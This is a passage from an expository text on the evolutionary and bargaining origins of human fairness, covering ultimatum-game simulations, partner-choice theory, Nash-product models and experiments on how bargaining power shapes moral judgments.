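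In an anonymous one-off experiment, though, refusing an unfair offer earns nobody a reputation. Reputation can explain these refusals only if people have a disposition that evolved among acquaintances and that they cannot easily suppress. This seems quite plausible for an emotion such as anger. Other researchers have nevertheless tried to show that refusals could survive even among strangers.

### Refusals that survive by chance

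*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) models proposers and responders who divide 40 units. Proposers can offer any whole number from 1 to 40, and each responder has a minimum in the same range, the lowest offer they will accept. At the start, all offers are equally common, as are all minimums, and those that earn more then spread.

At first, only one responder in forty accepts an offer of 1, so proposers who make very low offers disappear quickly. Once they are gone, responders lose nothing by being willing to refuse such offers, and selection no longer works against that willingness. Offers in the simulation settle at 9, a little over 20 per cent of the sum.

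This could be an accident of letting low offers die out completely, so Gale and colleagues made sure that they never did. At every moment a fraction δ of the players misread the game and learn a strategy at random. The share of players who use a given strategy then changes at the rate

(1 − δ) × share × (its payoff − average payoff) + δ × (1/40 − share)

Selection makes some strategies rare, but random mistakes keep bringing them back. Some proposers therefore always make low offers, and responders who refuse them always lose something. But if only a few proposers make low offers, the loss is tiny, and random mistakes can replace these responders as fast as selection removes them.

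A minority of responders who refuse low offers is enough to keep offers up. A proposer who offers 9 keeps 31, and one who offers 8 keeps 32. If everyone accepts 9, a proposer earns less on average by offering 8 instead once more than one responder in 32 refuses it. Offering 1 earns less than offering 9 once about a fifth of responders refuse it.

The result depends on which side is noisier, meaning that it makes more mistakes. When both sides were equally noisy, the usual offer settled at 7. It settled at 9 when responders were ten times noisier than proposers, but at only 2 or 3 when proposers were ten times noisier. Gale and colleagues argue that responders should be the noisier side because they lose less by making mistakes. A responder who refuses 1 unit loses only that unit, whereas a proposer whose offer is refused loses nearly everything and so has more reason to be careful.

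This explains well why some refusals persist, but offers of 20 per cent are only about half the size of those people make in experiments. Gale and colleagues suggest that players bring habits from everyday bargaining, where power is more evenly balanced, and so start far from the selfish outcome. That may be true, but then everyday bargaining accounts for much of the fairness.

Rand and colleagues got closer to the experimental figures with a different kind of randomness. In their simulations, 100 players all play each other in both roles. One player at a time then drops out, and a newcomer usually copies somebody. The chance of being copied is proportional to

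exp(w × payoff)

where w is the intensity of selection. If w is 0.1, a player who earns 1 is only about 5 per cent more likely to be copied than a player who earns half as much. Selection is this weak when people cannot easily tell who is successful, or when the game matters little to their lives. With some probability u, the newcomer copies nobody and picks an offer and a minimum at random.

If newcomers rarely pick a strategy at random, the population never contains more than two strategies at once, so a strategy succeeds by beating one rival at a time. Suppose a fairer player offers a third and accepts nothing less, while a stingy player offers a fifth and accepts nothing less. When the fairer player proposes, the stingy player accepts the third, and the fairer player keeps two thirds. When the stingy player proposes, the fairer player refuses the fifth, and both get nothing. By refusing,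 the fairer player gives up a fifth but stops the rival from getting four fifths.

Why a third, then, and not a half? A player who offers and demands x, with x below a half, beats every stingier player by 1 − 2x. Raising x means beating more kinds of player, but by less. If the rival is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the average advantage over stingier players adds up to x(1 − 2x), and the net result against more generous ones to x − x². The total is

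2x − 3x²

which is largest at x = 1/3.

If newcomers pick at random very often, all strategies are present at once and the best one is different. An offer of p succeeds with a fraction p of the responders, so a proposer earns p(1 − p) on average and does best by offering half. A responder does best by accepting everything. Real populations presumably lie somewhere in between. When selection is very weak and Nu, the population size times u, is greater than 1, the most common strategy is

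offer = (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu), minimum = 1/(2 + Nu)

With Nu = 2, this gives an offer of 37.5 per cent and a minimum demand of 25 per cent, both in the range that experimenters find. Refusing low offers therefore depends on weak selection, and offering more than one demands depends on frequent random choices.

Rand and colleagues also tested the idea on 140 people, who played online for 40 cents. Those who said it was hard to tell who was successful in their daily lives offered more and demanded more. Those who thought first impressions unreliable offered more but did not demand more. Both results fit the model, but each rests on one survey question, and people who answer differently may differ in many other ways.

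Akdeniz and van Veelen make the more serious objection that randomly chosen new strategies tend to raise offers and minimums. Strategies picked at random from the whole range have an average offer and minimum of one half. Selection pushes both below that, so random newcomers raise them more often than they lower them. When they let newcomers differ from the players they copied by at most a tenth of the sum, offers and minimums fell considerably, both in this model and in that of Gale and colleagues. Weakening selection further raises them again, but it would in almost any model, because with no selection the average drifts to one half.

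Rand and colleagues can partly answer this, because fair strategies are also the most common ones in their simulations, and drift towards the middle would not explain that. But very weak selection has other consequences that do not match the evidence. When random changes are rare, nearly everyone in the simulated population makes the same offer at any given moment, and that offer wanders across almost the whole range over time. In real populations, offers vary a lot from person to person, and populations differ from each other much less than this. The average simulated offer also falls below the average minimum that responders will accept almost as often as it rises above it, whereas real proposers adjust their offers to what responders will accept.

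Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled the minimum offers that players in eight studies said they would accept, and found fewer below 25 per cent of the sum than between 25 and 50 per cent. This is a further problem for any model in which refusing only loses money, because such a model predicts that lower minimums are more common, with zero the most common. Noise may help refusals to persist, but the evidence suggests that refusing also brings some benefit.

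### Preferences that pay without aiming to

The players in these simulations have fixed offers and minimums, whereas most people choose based on what they want. In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed a way to model this, now called the indirect evolutionary approach. In their models, a player's preferences, which may include a dislike of inequality, determine her choices, but only the money or food she ends up with determines how fast her preferences spread. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, used this approach to study why people take revenge when the damage is already done.

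Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows how a costly preference can make its owner richer. A responder who puts a weight of 1 on being behind refuses any offer below a third of the money. If the proposer can see this, he offers her a third, while a selfish responder gets almost nothing. She ends up with more money than the selfish responder, although she wasn't trying to, and she never has to refuse an offer.

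Suppose that proposers cannot tell responders apart, and that a fraction f of responders refuse anything less than a third of the sum. A proposer who offers everyone a third keeps two thirds for certain. One who offers almost nothing keeps nearly the whole sum, but only when the responder is selfish, so he averages about 1 − f. Proposers therefore offer a third if f is greater than one third. But selfish responders then get a third as well, because other people would refuse less. When a proposer makes a low offer by mistake, selfish responders accept it and do better than the refusers, who get nothing.

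Much therefore depends on whether players can see each other's type. Torsell writes in *Egalitarianism and Evolution* that Güth and Yaari's result relies on this. Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler later found that refusals can persist when players know only how common each type is. Rand and colleagues note that this works only in very small groups, where holding a rival back is worth a small loss. In a 2023 model by Kim and Lee, players who dislike inequality also win out when others can recognise them, but uncertainty about players' types can undo the result.

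### Fair-minded and selfish learners

Torsell shows that a dislike of inequality can spread even when others can't see it, if people have time to learn about each other's behaviour. Two players spend a lifetime of 50 rounds together playing the Nash demand game, in which each can claim 2.5, 5 or 7.5 of 10 units.

Selfish players care only about their own payoff. Fair-minded players also dislike inequality, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, with a weight of 0.25 on both being behind and being ahead. This dislike is mild enough that a fair-minded player still prefers getting 7.5 while her partner gets 2.5, which she values at 6.25, to an equal split, which she values at 5.

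Both kinds of player learn by fictitious play, which means they assume that a partner will keep claiming each amount about as often as before. Each player tallies the partner's claims, treats the proportions as probabilities, and makes the claim with the highest expected utility. The tallies start with random numbers, so players begin with different guesses. Players don't know each other's type, and they don't plan ahead.

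Selfish and fair-minded players react differently to the same tally. Suppose a player expects her partner to claim either 5 or 7.5. A selfish player claims only 2.5 once the chance of 7.5 is above 50 per cent. A fair-minded player does so only above about 71 per cent, because she values a small share less when her partner gets a large one. If the partner seems likely to claim either 2.5 or 5, a selfish player claims 7.5 once the chance of 2.5 is above 67 per cent, and a fair-minded player once it is above 73 per cent. Fair-minded players are therefore slightly less greedy than selfish ones and much less willing to give in.

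Torsell simulated each kind of pair 100,000 times:

| Pair | Ended with equal shares | Rounds needed to settle | Average earnings in 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish players | 82% | 6.1 | 228 each |
| One of each | 90% | 4.9 | Selfish 223, fair-minded 236 |
| Two fair-minded players | 95% | 2.8 | 234 each |

Two players who split equally from the first round would earn 250 each. Pairs fall short mainly because their early claims add up to more than the 10 units available, or because both claim too little and leave some units unused. Fair-minded pairs waste less because both players claim 5 unless they have strong evidence against it, so they settle more than three rounds sooner than selfish pairs.

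When a fair-minded player is paired with a selfish one, the fair-minded player gains mostly by holding out, and the selfish player does worse because it is more flexible. The fair-minded player ended up with the larger share in about 7 per cent of all runs, compared with 2 per cent for the selfish player.

Fair-minded players earn more than selfish ones whoever the partner is, 236 against 228 with a selfish partner and 234 against 223 with a fair-minded one. If a fraction f of the population is fair-minded and people meet at random, their average lead is 8 + 3f, which is always positive. By the replicator formula, a fair-minded minority of 10 per cent would grow to about 10.3 per cent in one generation and keep growing until no selfish players were left. The same happens under any process in which types that earn more grow faster. Fair-minded players took over in 990 of 1,000 simulated populations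 of 200 players. The other ten populations had started with very few fair-minded players.

Two fair-minded players do even better if they dislike inequality more strongly. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.25, they split equally from the first round and earn the full 250.

The players in this model need no reputation because each pair has 50 rounds to find out how stubborn the partner is. In Güth and Yaari's model, players can instead see each other's types. Relying on repeated play limits what this model can explain. In a single ultimatum game with a stranger, a responder with a weight of 0.25 refuses anything below a sixth of the sum, and the stranger has no later round in which to offer more.

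The game also helps fair-minded players because both players are in the same position and an equal split is always available, so a dislike of inequality draws them towards the division that even selfish pairs usually settle on. That dislike might help less between landowners and tenants, whose positions differ. The size of the advantage also depends on the possible claims. When the unequal claims are 1 and 9, fair-minded players earn 194 with a selfish partner, whereas two selfish players earn only 179 each. When the claims are 4 and 6, players earn about 222 each in every pairing, except that two fair-minded players earn 223 each. Fair-minded players then never do worse, but they do better only with each other, and the theorem that guarantees their takeover no longer applies.

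Torsell considers only two sets of preferences and one game, and warns against concluding that everybody should have evolved to dislike inequality. A spiteful person, or one who valued equality only in some games, might do better than either type. People react differently to computers than to human proposers, which suggests that real preferences are more complicated than the formula.

Even so, the model changes the dispute between inborn and bargained fairness. The fair-minded players simply dislike unequal shares, as naturalists say people do, without calculating that fairness benefits them. But the dislike spreads because of the advantage it gives them in bargaining. Nobody in Torsell's population chooses to be fair-minded, which avoids a difficulty in Gauthier's theory, where a selfish person had to choose to become a cooperator and then had no selfish reason to act like one. Children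 can get the preference from their parents' genes or from their example, as long as those who bargain well pass it on more often. However, the players must stay with the partner they are given for all 50 rounds, whereas people who get bad terms can often leave and look for someone better.

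## Could an inborn sense of fairness be the product of bargaining?

The freedom to leave a bad partner is central to the theory of Baumard and colleagues, who try to join the two accounts of fairness. They start with a puzzle about contract theories. When people share profits, help others or punish wrongdoers, they behave much as if they had negotiated a contract, but they never did. Darwin solved a similar puzzle in biology by using natural selection to explain why living things look designed although nobody designed them. Baumard and colleagues think natural selection also explains this contract-like behaviour, because it favoured those who did best in the competition for partners.

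On this account, bargaining is the ultimate explanation of fairness and an inborn disposition is the proximate one. A responder who turns down 2 euros out of 10 does so simply because she is angry, but she gets angry at such offers because her ancestors could usually find a better deal elsewhere.

### The freedom to leave

Biologists call this kind of competition partner choice. Hammerstein and Noë (2016) explain in *Biological trade and markets* that market-like situations arise wherever organisms can choose whom they trade with. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish, its clients, but would rather eat the mucus that protects their skin. When it bites into the mucus, the client swims off to another cleaner. The client leaves to get better service, not to punish the cleaner, but a cleaner that cheats too often still loses its clients.

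The same freedom changes which terms people will accept. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Ben put up with Ann's regular cheating because he had nobody else to deal with. With a partner who always kept the deal, he would average 2 instead of 1.33, so he would stay with Ann only if such a partner were hard to find.

Now suppose Ann and Ben must divide 100 that they can produce only together. Ann can expect 50 from another partner, but finding one would cost her 5, so leaving is worth 45 to her and she refuses anything less. If Ben is in the same position, any deal they make gives each of them between 45 and 55. With a search cost of 1, the range narrows to between 49 and 51. Refusing an offer of 20 leaves Ann 25 better off here, whereas in the ultimatum game it is a sacrifice.

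This example assumes that Ann can expect 50 elsewhere, which the theory has to explain. Suppose instead that whoever organises a fishing trip customarily gets 70 and whoever joins it gets 30. If people organise trips as often as they join them, they average 50 under this custom, or under any other that shares out the whole 100. Someone who is offered 30 can leave, spend 5 on the search and expect 50 from the next trip, so she refuses less than 45 and the custom collapses. Baumard and colleagues base their theory on a similar model that André and Baumard published in 2011. In that model, a person's power within a deal matters less than their opportunities outside it, and people with equal opportunities get the same return on whatever they put in.

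Offering too little leaves a person without partners, but offering too much means earning less. If Ann keeps only 40, many people will want to work with her, but she cannot work with all of them at once, and she earns 10 less per trip than people who keep half.

In experiments, however, competition for partners often makes people over-generous or over-selfish, as Debove, André and Baumard note in *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015). When nine proposers competed for one responder, for example, the responder ended up with practically everything. But those players could not change roles. If they could, proposers who were earning nothing would become responders until both roles paid equally. Baumard and colleagues therefore expect fair terms where each partner could also play the other's role with somebody else.

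Anthropologists' reports suggest that foragers had at least some of this freedom. The Hadza of Tanzania change camps so easily that one party to a quarrel often moves away without admitting there is one. A Chenchu man in India who falls out with his group usually has two or three other groups he can join, but if he is known to be selfish or violent, perhaps none of them will keep him for long.

### Reward according to contribution

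Partners often contribute different amounts. Suppose a trip takes three days of Ann's time and one day of Ben's, and brings in 80. If they split it equally, Ben earns 40 a day and Ann about 13. Ann would do better to spend her three days doing jobs like Ben's on three other trips, which would bring her 120. If Ann gets 60 and Ben 20, she has no reason to leave, because both earn 20 a day. The result resembles Binmore's proportional rule, except that the market for partners, rather than each society's custom, determines how much a person's claim counts.

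Talent affects bargaining in a similar way. Suppose two skilled hunters bring in 120 units of food together, two ordinary hunters 80, and a mixed pair 100. A skilled hunter can get 60 by pairing with another skilled hunter, and an ordinary hunter can get 40 by pairing with another ordinary one, so a mixed pair can agree only on 60 for the skilled hunter and 40 for the ordinary one. If the mixed pair brought in 110, each would still get at least that much, but their outside options would not determine who gets the remaining 10.

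In 2013, Baumard and colleagues acknowledged that a formal proof for unequal contributions would need more modelling. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, Debove, Baumard and André (2017) modelled a population of people who produce a resource together and divide it, to explain how reward according to contribution could have evolved.

People judge strength differently from skill. A strong person can often force a weak one to accept less, but people consider this unfair. Debove, Baumard and André, in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, call this insensitivity to power one of the hallmarks of human fairness. Partner choice offers a simple explanation. If strength does not help to catch fish, a strong fisherman is worth no more to his partners than a weak one, and his threats do not work on people who can leave before he carries them out.

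### Sincere and calculating partners

A clever egoist could do everything the theory has required so far, so Baumard and colleagues propose that morality evolved in two steps. At first, people offered fair terms because they calculated that it would benefit them. Then, as they competed for partners, selection favoured those who valued fairness for its own sake, because they were more reliable than calculating partners, who cheat whenever they think nobody will find out.

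This works only if people can tell a fair person from a calculating one. Baumard and colleagues argue that a calculating person will eventually misjudge whether anyone is watching, and that gossip can then ruin his reputation throughout the community. People also look for signs of motive. In an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, participants read about a hospital administrator who could save a boy's life or the hospital a million dollars. They thought better of him if he chose the boy quickly than if he hesitated. Pradel and colleagues had 122 secondary school students play an anonymous dictator game and then guess what their classmates had given. The students guessed better than chance, and generous students tended to be friends with each other.

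Baumard and colleagues describe their theory as, in a way, a translation of Gauthier's into evolutionary and psychological terms. Unlike Gauthier's, their theory doesn't have to give selfish people a reason to keep their bargains, because people who already care about fairness need no further reason.

Herbert Gintis objects in a published comment that if faking morality had been advantageous, people would have evolved the ability to do it. This is a serious problem because people who spot fakers better than chance can still miss many of them, so a population of mostly sincere people could presumably support some skilled fakers. Redouan Bshary and Nichola Raihani add that people behave more cooperatively when they can gain prestige by it. Baumard and colleagues accept that people often act for their reputation, but say that most also respect others' interests when they are anonymous and have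 nothing to gain.

Bshary and Raihani, who study cleaner wrasse, also doubt that partner choice requires a sense of fairness. At the 12 cleaning stations Bshary observed, visiting fish jolted on average two or three times per 100 seconds, a sign that the cleaner had bitten them. The cleaners thus offered nearly uniform terms, probably because each had learned what benefited it, not because they had agreed on an acceptable level of cheating. Baumard and colleagues reply that a client needs to know only one thing about a cleaner, whereas people cooperate in so many ways that they look for partners who will be fair in unforeseen situations. That is plausible, but it means that partner choice produces a sense of fairness only in combination with other things, such as varied forms of cooperation and gossip about absent people.

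### What people reward

If people's sense of fairness evolved in a market for partners, they should divide money according to what each person contributed. In the usual dictator game nobody has contributed anything, so experimenters have added a stage in which players earn the money.

How much people give depends heavily on who earned the money. Cherry and colleagues let some players earn 10 or 40 dollars in a quiz and then decide how much to give to someone who had not taken it. Of those with 10 dollars, 79 per cent gave nothing, compared with 19 per cent when the money was unearned. With 40 dollars, the figures were 70 and 15 per cent. In a Canadian experiment by Oxoby and Spraggon, the recipient sometimes earned the money instead. Everyone who took the test got at least 10 dollars, and good answers raised this to 20 or 40. The most common gift was 10 of the 20 dollars and 30 of the 40,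 exactly what the recipient had earned beyond the guaranteed 10.

Frohlich and colleagues paid pairs of players a dollar for each spelling error they corrected. One player in each pair, the dictator, then divided the joint earnings. Of 73 dictators, 30 left their partner exactly what the partner's corrections had earned. Among the 35 who had corrected fewer errors than their partner, 8 gave away more than half. Fehr and Schmidt's formula, with equal payoffs as the standard, cannot explain these 8 gifts. It predicts that a dictator will never give away more than half, because doing so leaves him with less money and puts him behind his partner.

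Cappelen and colleagues tested which contributions people think it is fair to reward. Players typed out a text, and their earnings depended on how long they chose to work, how fast they typed and a price per word that the experimenters set arbitrarily. Almost 80 per cent of players thought it fair to reward working time, and almost 80 per cent thought it unfair to reward the arbitrary price. Almost 70 per cent thought it fair to reward speed. A philosopher who holds people responsible only for their choices would not reward speed, because much of it is beyond a typist's control. Baumard and colleagues expected people to reward it, because a fast typist is a valuable partner regardless of why she is fast.

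Adults may have learned at school and at work that pay depends on performance, so evidence from young children matters more. Baumard and two colleagues found that children as young as three gave more to a character who had contributed more to making something. Baumard and colleagues also report an early concern for justice among children in Asian societies. But in the study by Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, Samburu children did not take contributions into account, which is hard to reconcile with a universal sense of merit.

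Baumard and colleagues argue that such differences arise because people who share the same sense of fairness face different situations or hold different beliefs about them. In one survey they cite, 54 per cent of Europeans but only 30 per cent of Americans thought that luck determines income, which could explain why Europeans favour more redistribution. Carolyn Lesorogol's work with Samburu adults shows how much the situation matters. In a standard dictator game, they gave 41 per cent on average. When she asked them to imagine that the money was a goat and that the other player had arrived while they were dividing the meat, they gave 19 per cent, close to what custom requires of a host.

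This explanation is useful, but it can be made to fit almost anything. David Kirkby, Wolfram Hinzen and John Mikhail object that Baumard and colleagues set no limit on what can count as an entitlement. Without a limit, it is close to a truism that people divide things according to what they think each person is entitled to. Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden point to experiments in which all players face the same situation and have the same correct information about it. Some still divide equally, some reward production, and 20 to 30 per cent accept even inequalities that come from pure luck. Different beliefs about the facts cannot explain this, so the claim that all people share one sense of fairness seems too strong. People may all tend to see contributions as relevant but disagree about which ones matter.

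### Reputation and the Nash product

André, Debove and colleagues (2022), in *Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer*, a preprint also listed as *An evolutionary contractualist theory of morality*, start from a more general idea. People need to look like good investments to potential partners. In every interaction they therefore face a trade-off between taking as much as they can now and building a reputation that will bring them more later. In a simple model with two players, natural selection leads people to maximise the generalised Nash product:

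(x − x₀)^α × (y − y₀)^β

This is the ordinary Nash product with two weights, α and β, added as exponents. When the weights are equal, the weighted and ordinary solutions are the same.

A simplified case shows why a trade-off with reputation can lead to a product. Someone's total earnings are what she gains per deal times the number of deals she gets. If other people offer her more deals the more her partners gain, the number of deals depends on y. Set the disagreement payoffs to zero and let the number of deals be proportional to y^k, where k measures how strongly partners respond to her reputation. Her total earnings are then proportional to

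x × y^k

which is a generalised Nash product with weights of 1 and k. She does not have to care about her partner's gain for it to appear in the formula.

If each deal creates 100, she earns most by keeping 100/(1 + k). With k = 1 she keeps half. The product of the two shares is then 2,500, compared with 900 if she kept 90. With k = 1/2 she keeps about 67, and with k = 2 about 33. If nobody knows or cares how she treats her partners, k is zero and she keeps everything.

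André and colleagues conclude that moral cognition itself maximises this product. On this view, people don't need to bargain or calculate as Nash's ideally rational bargainers do, because natural selection has built the solution into their moral sense. But whether the solution is fair depends on the quantities in it. Unequal weights lead to unequal shares, and because gains are measured from the disagreement payoffs, a person who can more easily do without the deal still gets more.

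### Luck and need

Cappelen and Tungodden argue that in a market for partners, people who are free to leave must get the full value of their contribution, whether it comes from effort, skill or luck. They conclude that such a market should make everyone a libertarian who accepts all inequalities in earnings, but most people in their experiments object to rewarding luck.

The best answer is probably that luck in these experiments does not last. A fisherman who happens to find a shoal one day is no more likely than anyone else to find one the next, so he has no better long-term prospects with other partners. Baumard and colleagues add that most people are averse to risk and would prefer partners who even out such windfalls. This fits an experiment by Dawes and colleagues, in which a computer gave players random incomes. Players could then spend one unit to raise or lower another player's income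 by three. They directed 71 per cent of their spending on lowering incomes at players with above-average incomes, and 62 per cent of their spending on raising incomes at players below the average.

But this answer distinguishes lasting advantages from passing ones, and people who object to luck usually have a different distinction in mind. Talent is partly luck, and so is inheriting a boat, but either can make someone a desirable partner for years. The theory can explain why people reward talent, but it has more trouble explaining why anyone would consider an inherited fortune unfair.

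Warneken also objects that an essential part of human fairness is setting merit aside for people in need. Baumard and colleagues treat such help as a form of insurance. If I lose 5 by helping you and you gain 40, we both benefit from a practice of helping as long as each of us is equally likely to need it. Among the Hiwi of Venezuela, families with dependent children get the largest shares of game and single people the smallest. People also seem to distinguish insurance from investment. The Maasai have a word, *osotua*, for a lasting bond between people who help each other when in need. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. When Lee Cronk told Maasai players that this was an osotua game, they sent less and expected less back, because both already had money and neither was in need.

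Insurance explains why people help a neighbour who is ill this month, but it gives them much less reason to support someone who will never be able to help anyone in return. A reputation for kindness might give them one, but Baumard and colleagues say partner choice favours help only where it is mutually advantageous. They allow that people may also have evolved altruistic dispositions. This concession is sensible, since many people would think it unfair to abandon a disabled child, but it leaves part of what people call fairness outside the theory.

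### Fair terms or merely common ones

The anthropologist Michael Alvard doubts that partner choice leads to fair terms. Fishermen on the Caribbean island of Dominica first pay for fuel out of their earnings, then give one share each to the boat's owner, the motor's owner and every crew member. Nobody will work with a man who breaks this rule. But they might equally refuse to work with anyone who broke a different rule, so they may enforce this one because it is common rather than because it is fair. Binmore, Daniel Fessler and Colin Holbrook also suspect that the folk theorem's many equilibria return when people choose partners.

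Baumard and colleagues concede part of this. If everyone hunts hares alone, a person who would rather hunt deer in a group cannot find partners, so partner choice does not automatically determine how much people cooperate. They expect this situation to change over time because some people are always more cooperative than others. But they argue that partner choice limits how people divide the gains, since nobody needs to accept worse terms than they could get elsewhere.

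That argument depends on people being able to change roles. A crewman on Dominica who thinks the boat's share is too large can change his position only if he can get a boat. In the valley of landowners and tenants, where tenants cannot become owners, being free to move may not help them at all. If all tenants get 30 out of 100 and moving costs 5, leaving is worth 25 to a tenant, so her landlord can cut her share to 25 without losing her. Once every landlord has done this, leaving is worth only 20, and the shares can fall again. Tenants escape this only if landlords compete for them or if tenants can do without a landlord.

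The philosopher Francesco Guala objects that outside options are one form of bargaining power, along with physical strength, wealth and allies. If fairness norms reflect bargaining power, they should be unfair wherever power is unequal. He points out that from about 10,000 BC, egalitarian foraging societies gave way to farming societies with castes and rulers. Early states arose on fertile land surrounded by desert, where people could not easily leave, and their myths and religions justified the privileges of those at the top. Guala suspects that people evolved only a general ability to create and follow norms, whose content varies with the society they live in.

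Baumard and colleagues answer the charge that fairness is merely bargaining power with the example of a shopkeeper who sells snow shovels. After a snowstorm he could charge more, and after a dry winter his customers could make him accept less. But people want partners who will not exploit every temporary advantage, so both sides do better in the long run with a price that reflects the shopkeeper's costs. This explains well why people get angry when a shopkeeper raises his prices after a storm, but it does not account for Guala's castes, because a peasant's weakness is not temporary.

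Those who think the sense of fairness is inborn could say that it evolved among foragers who could leave, and has outlasted the conditions that produced it. The two views then lead to different expectations about a tenant whose family has received 30 out of 100 for generations. If Guala is right, she may well consider 30 a fair share. If people inherit a sense that rewards should match contributions, she may accept 30 because she has to, but she should still feel cheated.

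## Do people's fairness judgments follow bargaining power?

Psychologists often study people who judge a division without having a stake in it. Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 to divide, and if they don't agree, Ann will get 20 from elsewhere and Ben will get nothing. An agreement adds 80 to what they would have without one. The Nash solution divides that 80 equally, so Ann gets 60 and Ben gets 40. A bystander whose sense of fairness imitates a bargain should consider this division fair. One with a fixed taste for equal shares should prefer 50 each, and one who feels sorry for Ben might give him more than half.

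A preference for a 60/40 split would be evidence against an inborn preference for equal shares. It would also suggest that most people do not share Rawls's objection to threat advantage. But it would not show that fairness is learned, because people could be born with a sense of fairness that takes outside options into account, as the partner-choice theory implies.

### Agreement without negotiation

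In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues argue that much of moral thinking is a substitute for negotiation that takes less effort. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would discuss it until they agreed. People rarely have the time or information for this, so they use shortcuts that come close enough to what they would have agreed on. "Resource-rational" means that a shortcut gives good results for the effort it takes.

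One kind of shortcut saves people the effort of working out new terms each time. Two housemates, for example, can agree once that whoever cooks doesn't wash up, instead of negotiating every evening. With the other kind, people imagine how a negotiation would go instead of holding one. Psychologists usually treat following rules and weighing consequences as competing ways of making moral judgments. Levine and colleagues think that both are often ways to approximate what people would agree on. This could explain why people change a rule, or make an exception to it, when circumstances change.

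The agreement people would reach does not always produce the most welfare. In an example from Levine and colleagues, two people divide ten tokens, each worth 1 dollar to the first person and 2 dollars to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, 20 dollars, but the first person would never agree to it. The Nash solution gives them five tokens each, worth 5 and 10 dollars, and Levine and colleagues expect most people to find this fairer. Giving both people the same dollar amount would require giving the first person about two thirds of the tokens.

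The theory also predicts that people with poor outside options will get less. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this is a difficulty, because many of us think people with almost no bargaining power still have basic rights. They don't claim their theory covers all of morality.

Virtual bargaining means imagining a negotiation to decide what to do. Suppose two players who cannot communicate each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first gets 10 and the second 9. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second 11. If their choices differ, both get nothing. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, so the players need another way to choose between them. The second player prefers B but can see that the first would never agree to it, so both choose A.

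Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested whether people reason like this about breaking rules. In one experiment, participants read about a stranger who offers a man called Hank money to alter his neighbour's property, for example a million dollars to paint the neighbour's house blue. People normally think you should leave other people's houses alone. But if Hank could ask, the neighbour might agree in return for enough of the money to repaint the house with plenty left over. The researchers made the story strange so that participants could not rely on an answer they already knew. They report that people's judgments matched what the parties would agree to, and that neither fixed rules nor adding up everyone's gains and losses could explain them.

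The researchers think this result depends on culture as well as on a mental process. People have to be able to imagine the negotiation, and an imagined agreement has to count in their culture as a reason for breaking a rule. Hank's story also doesn't test bargaining power, that is, whether people think someone who can more easily do without a deal should get better terms.

### Who should go down the well?

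In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* (2025), Le Pargneux and Cushman tested this in a series of experiments. They recruited 3,025 people in the United States, of whom 2,802 passed an attention check. In each scenario, two men would both benefit if one of them did something unpleasant. For example, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. If nobody goes, Frank loses much more than Sam, so Sam is in the stronger bargaining position.

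Some participants rated how appropriate it would be for Sam to ask Frank to go down, and others rated how appropriate it would be for Frank to ask Sam. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, Sam's request averaged 62 and Frank's 39. In other scenarios, a rocking canoe holds one man's expensive camera equipment and the other's lunch, and a business deal will earn one colleague a $100,000 bonus and the other nothing.

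The table shows the averages across scenarios. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| What the man does | Source of his bargaining power | Participants | Stronger party | Weaker party | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the other to do the job | Mostly stakes | 386 | 60 | 42 | 0.67 |
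| Refuses to do the job | Mostly stakes | 366 | 53 | 32 | 0.81 |
| Refuses (average of five moral ratings) | Mostly stakes | 364 | 46 | 31 | 0.73 |
| Asks (average of five moral ratings) | Alternatives | 460 | 55 | 52 | 0.13 |
| Refuses (average of five moral ratings) | Alternatives | 472 | 41 | 32 | 0.44 |

Participants held the weaker party to a stricter standard. They were close to neutral when the stronger party refused to do the job and left it to the other, but they thought it somewhat inappropriate when the weaker party did the same. They also thought worse of the weaker party as a person.

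But a bystander might reach these judgments without thinking about bargaining. It seems natural to say that Frank should get muddy because he has more to gain. Even someone who wants equal outcomes could agree. Frank will get back a wedding ring and Sam only a cheap watch, so giving Frank the unpleasant job makes their outcomes less unequal. We can't tell from scenarios like this one whether people care about bargaining power or about equality.

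Le Pargneux and Cushman discuss the first of these explanations, suggesting that "whoever has more at stake should do the work" may be a quick rule that usually gives the same answer as a bargain. They also note that a contractualist like Scanlon might accept the rule, because nobody could reasonably reject it. They think a desire to maximise total welfare is a less likely explanation.

One of the scenarios gives some support to this last judgment. Two colleagues, James and Bob, share a taxi that their company is paying for. It can get one of them home in 30 minutes and the other in 60. By train, James would need about two hours and Bob a little over one, which I will take as 70 minutes. If Bob gets out first, he saves 40 minutes and James saves 60. If James gets out first, he saves 90 minutes and Bob saves 10. The total is 100 minutes either way, so it doesn't favour either order. The product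 of the gains is 2,400 if Bob goes first and 900 if James does, so the Nash solution favours Bob. Participants also favoured Bob, rating his request at 63 and James's at 48. However, a bystander who only wanted both men to benefit about equally would also choose to drop Bob off first.

The experiments in which only the men's alternatives differed are a better test. Jim and Vince want to enter a beach volleyball tournament together, and one of them has to leave the beach early to register. Jim, the best player, could easily find another partner, but Vince could not. The prize is the same for both, so it gives no reason to send one rather than the other. In these scenarios, bargaining power made some difference to people's judgments when a man refused outright, but very little when he only asked. Le Pargneux and Cushman suggest that asking is fairly harmless whoever does it.

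In one of these scenarios, a block of flats loses its heating just before a snowstorm. One resident can stay with his partner across town and the other has nowhere to go. Participants rated a request from the man with nowhere to go slightly higher (51 against 49), but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that people assumed he had a good reason for needing help. If so, a lack of alternatives can make a person seem to deserve help even though it weakens his bargaining position.

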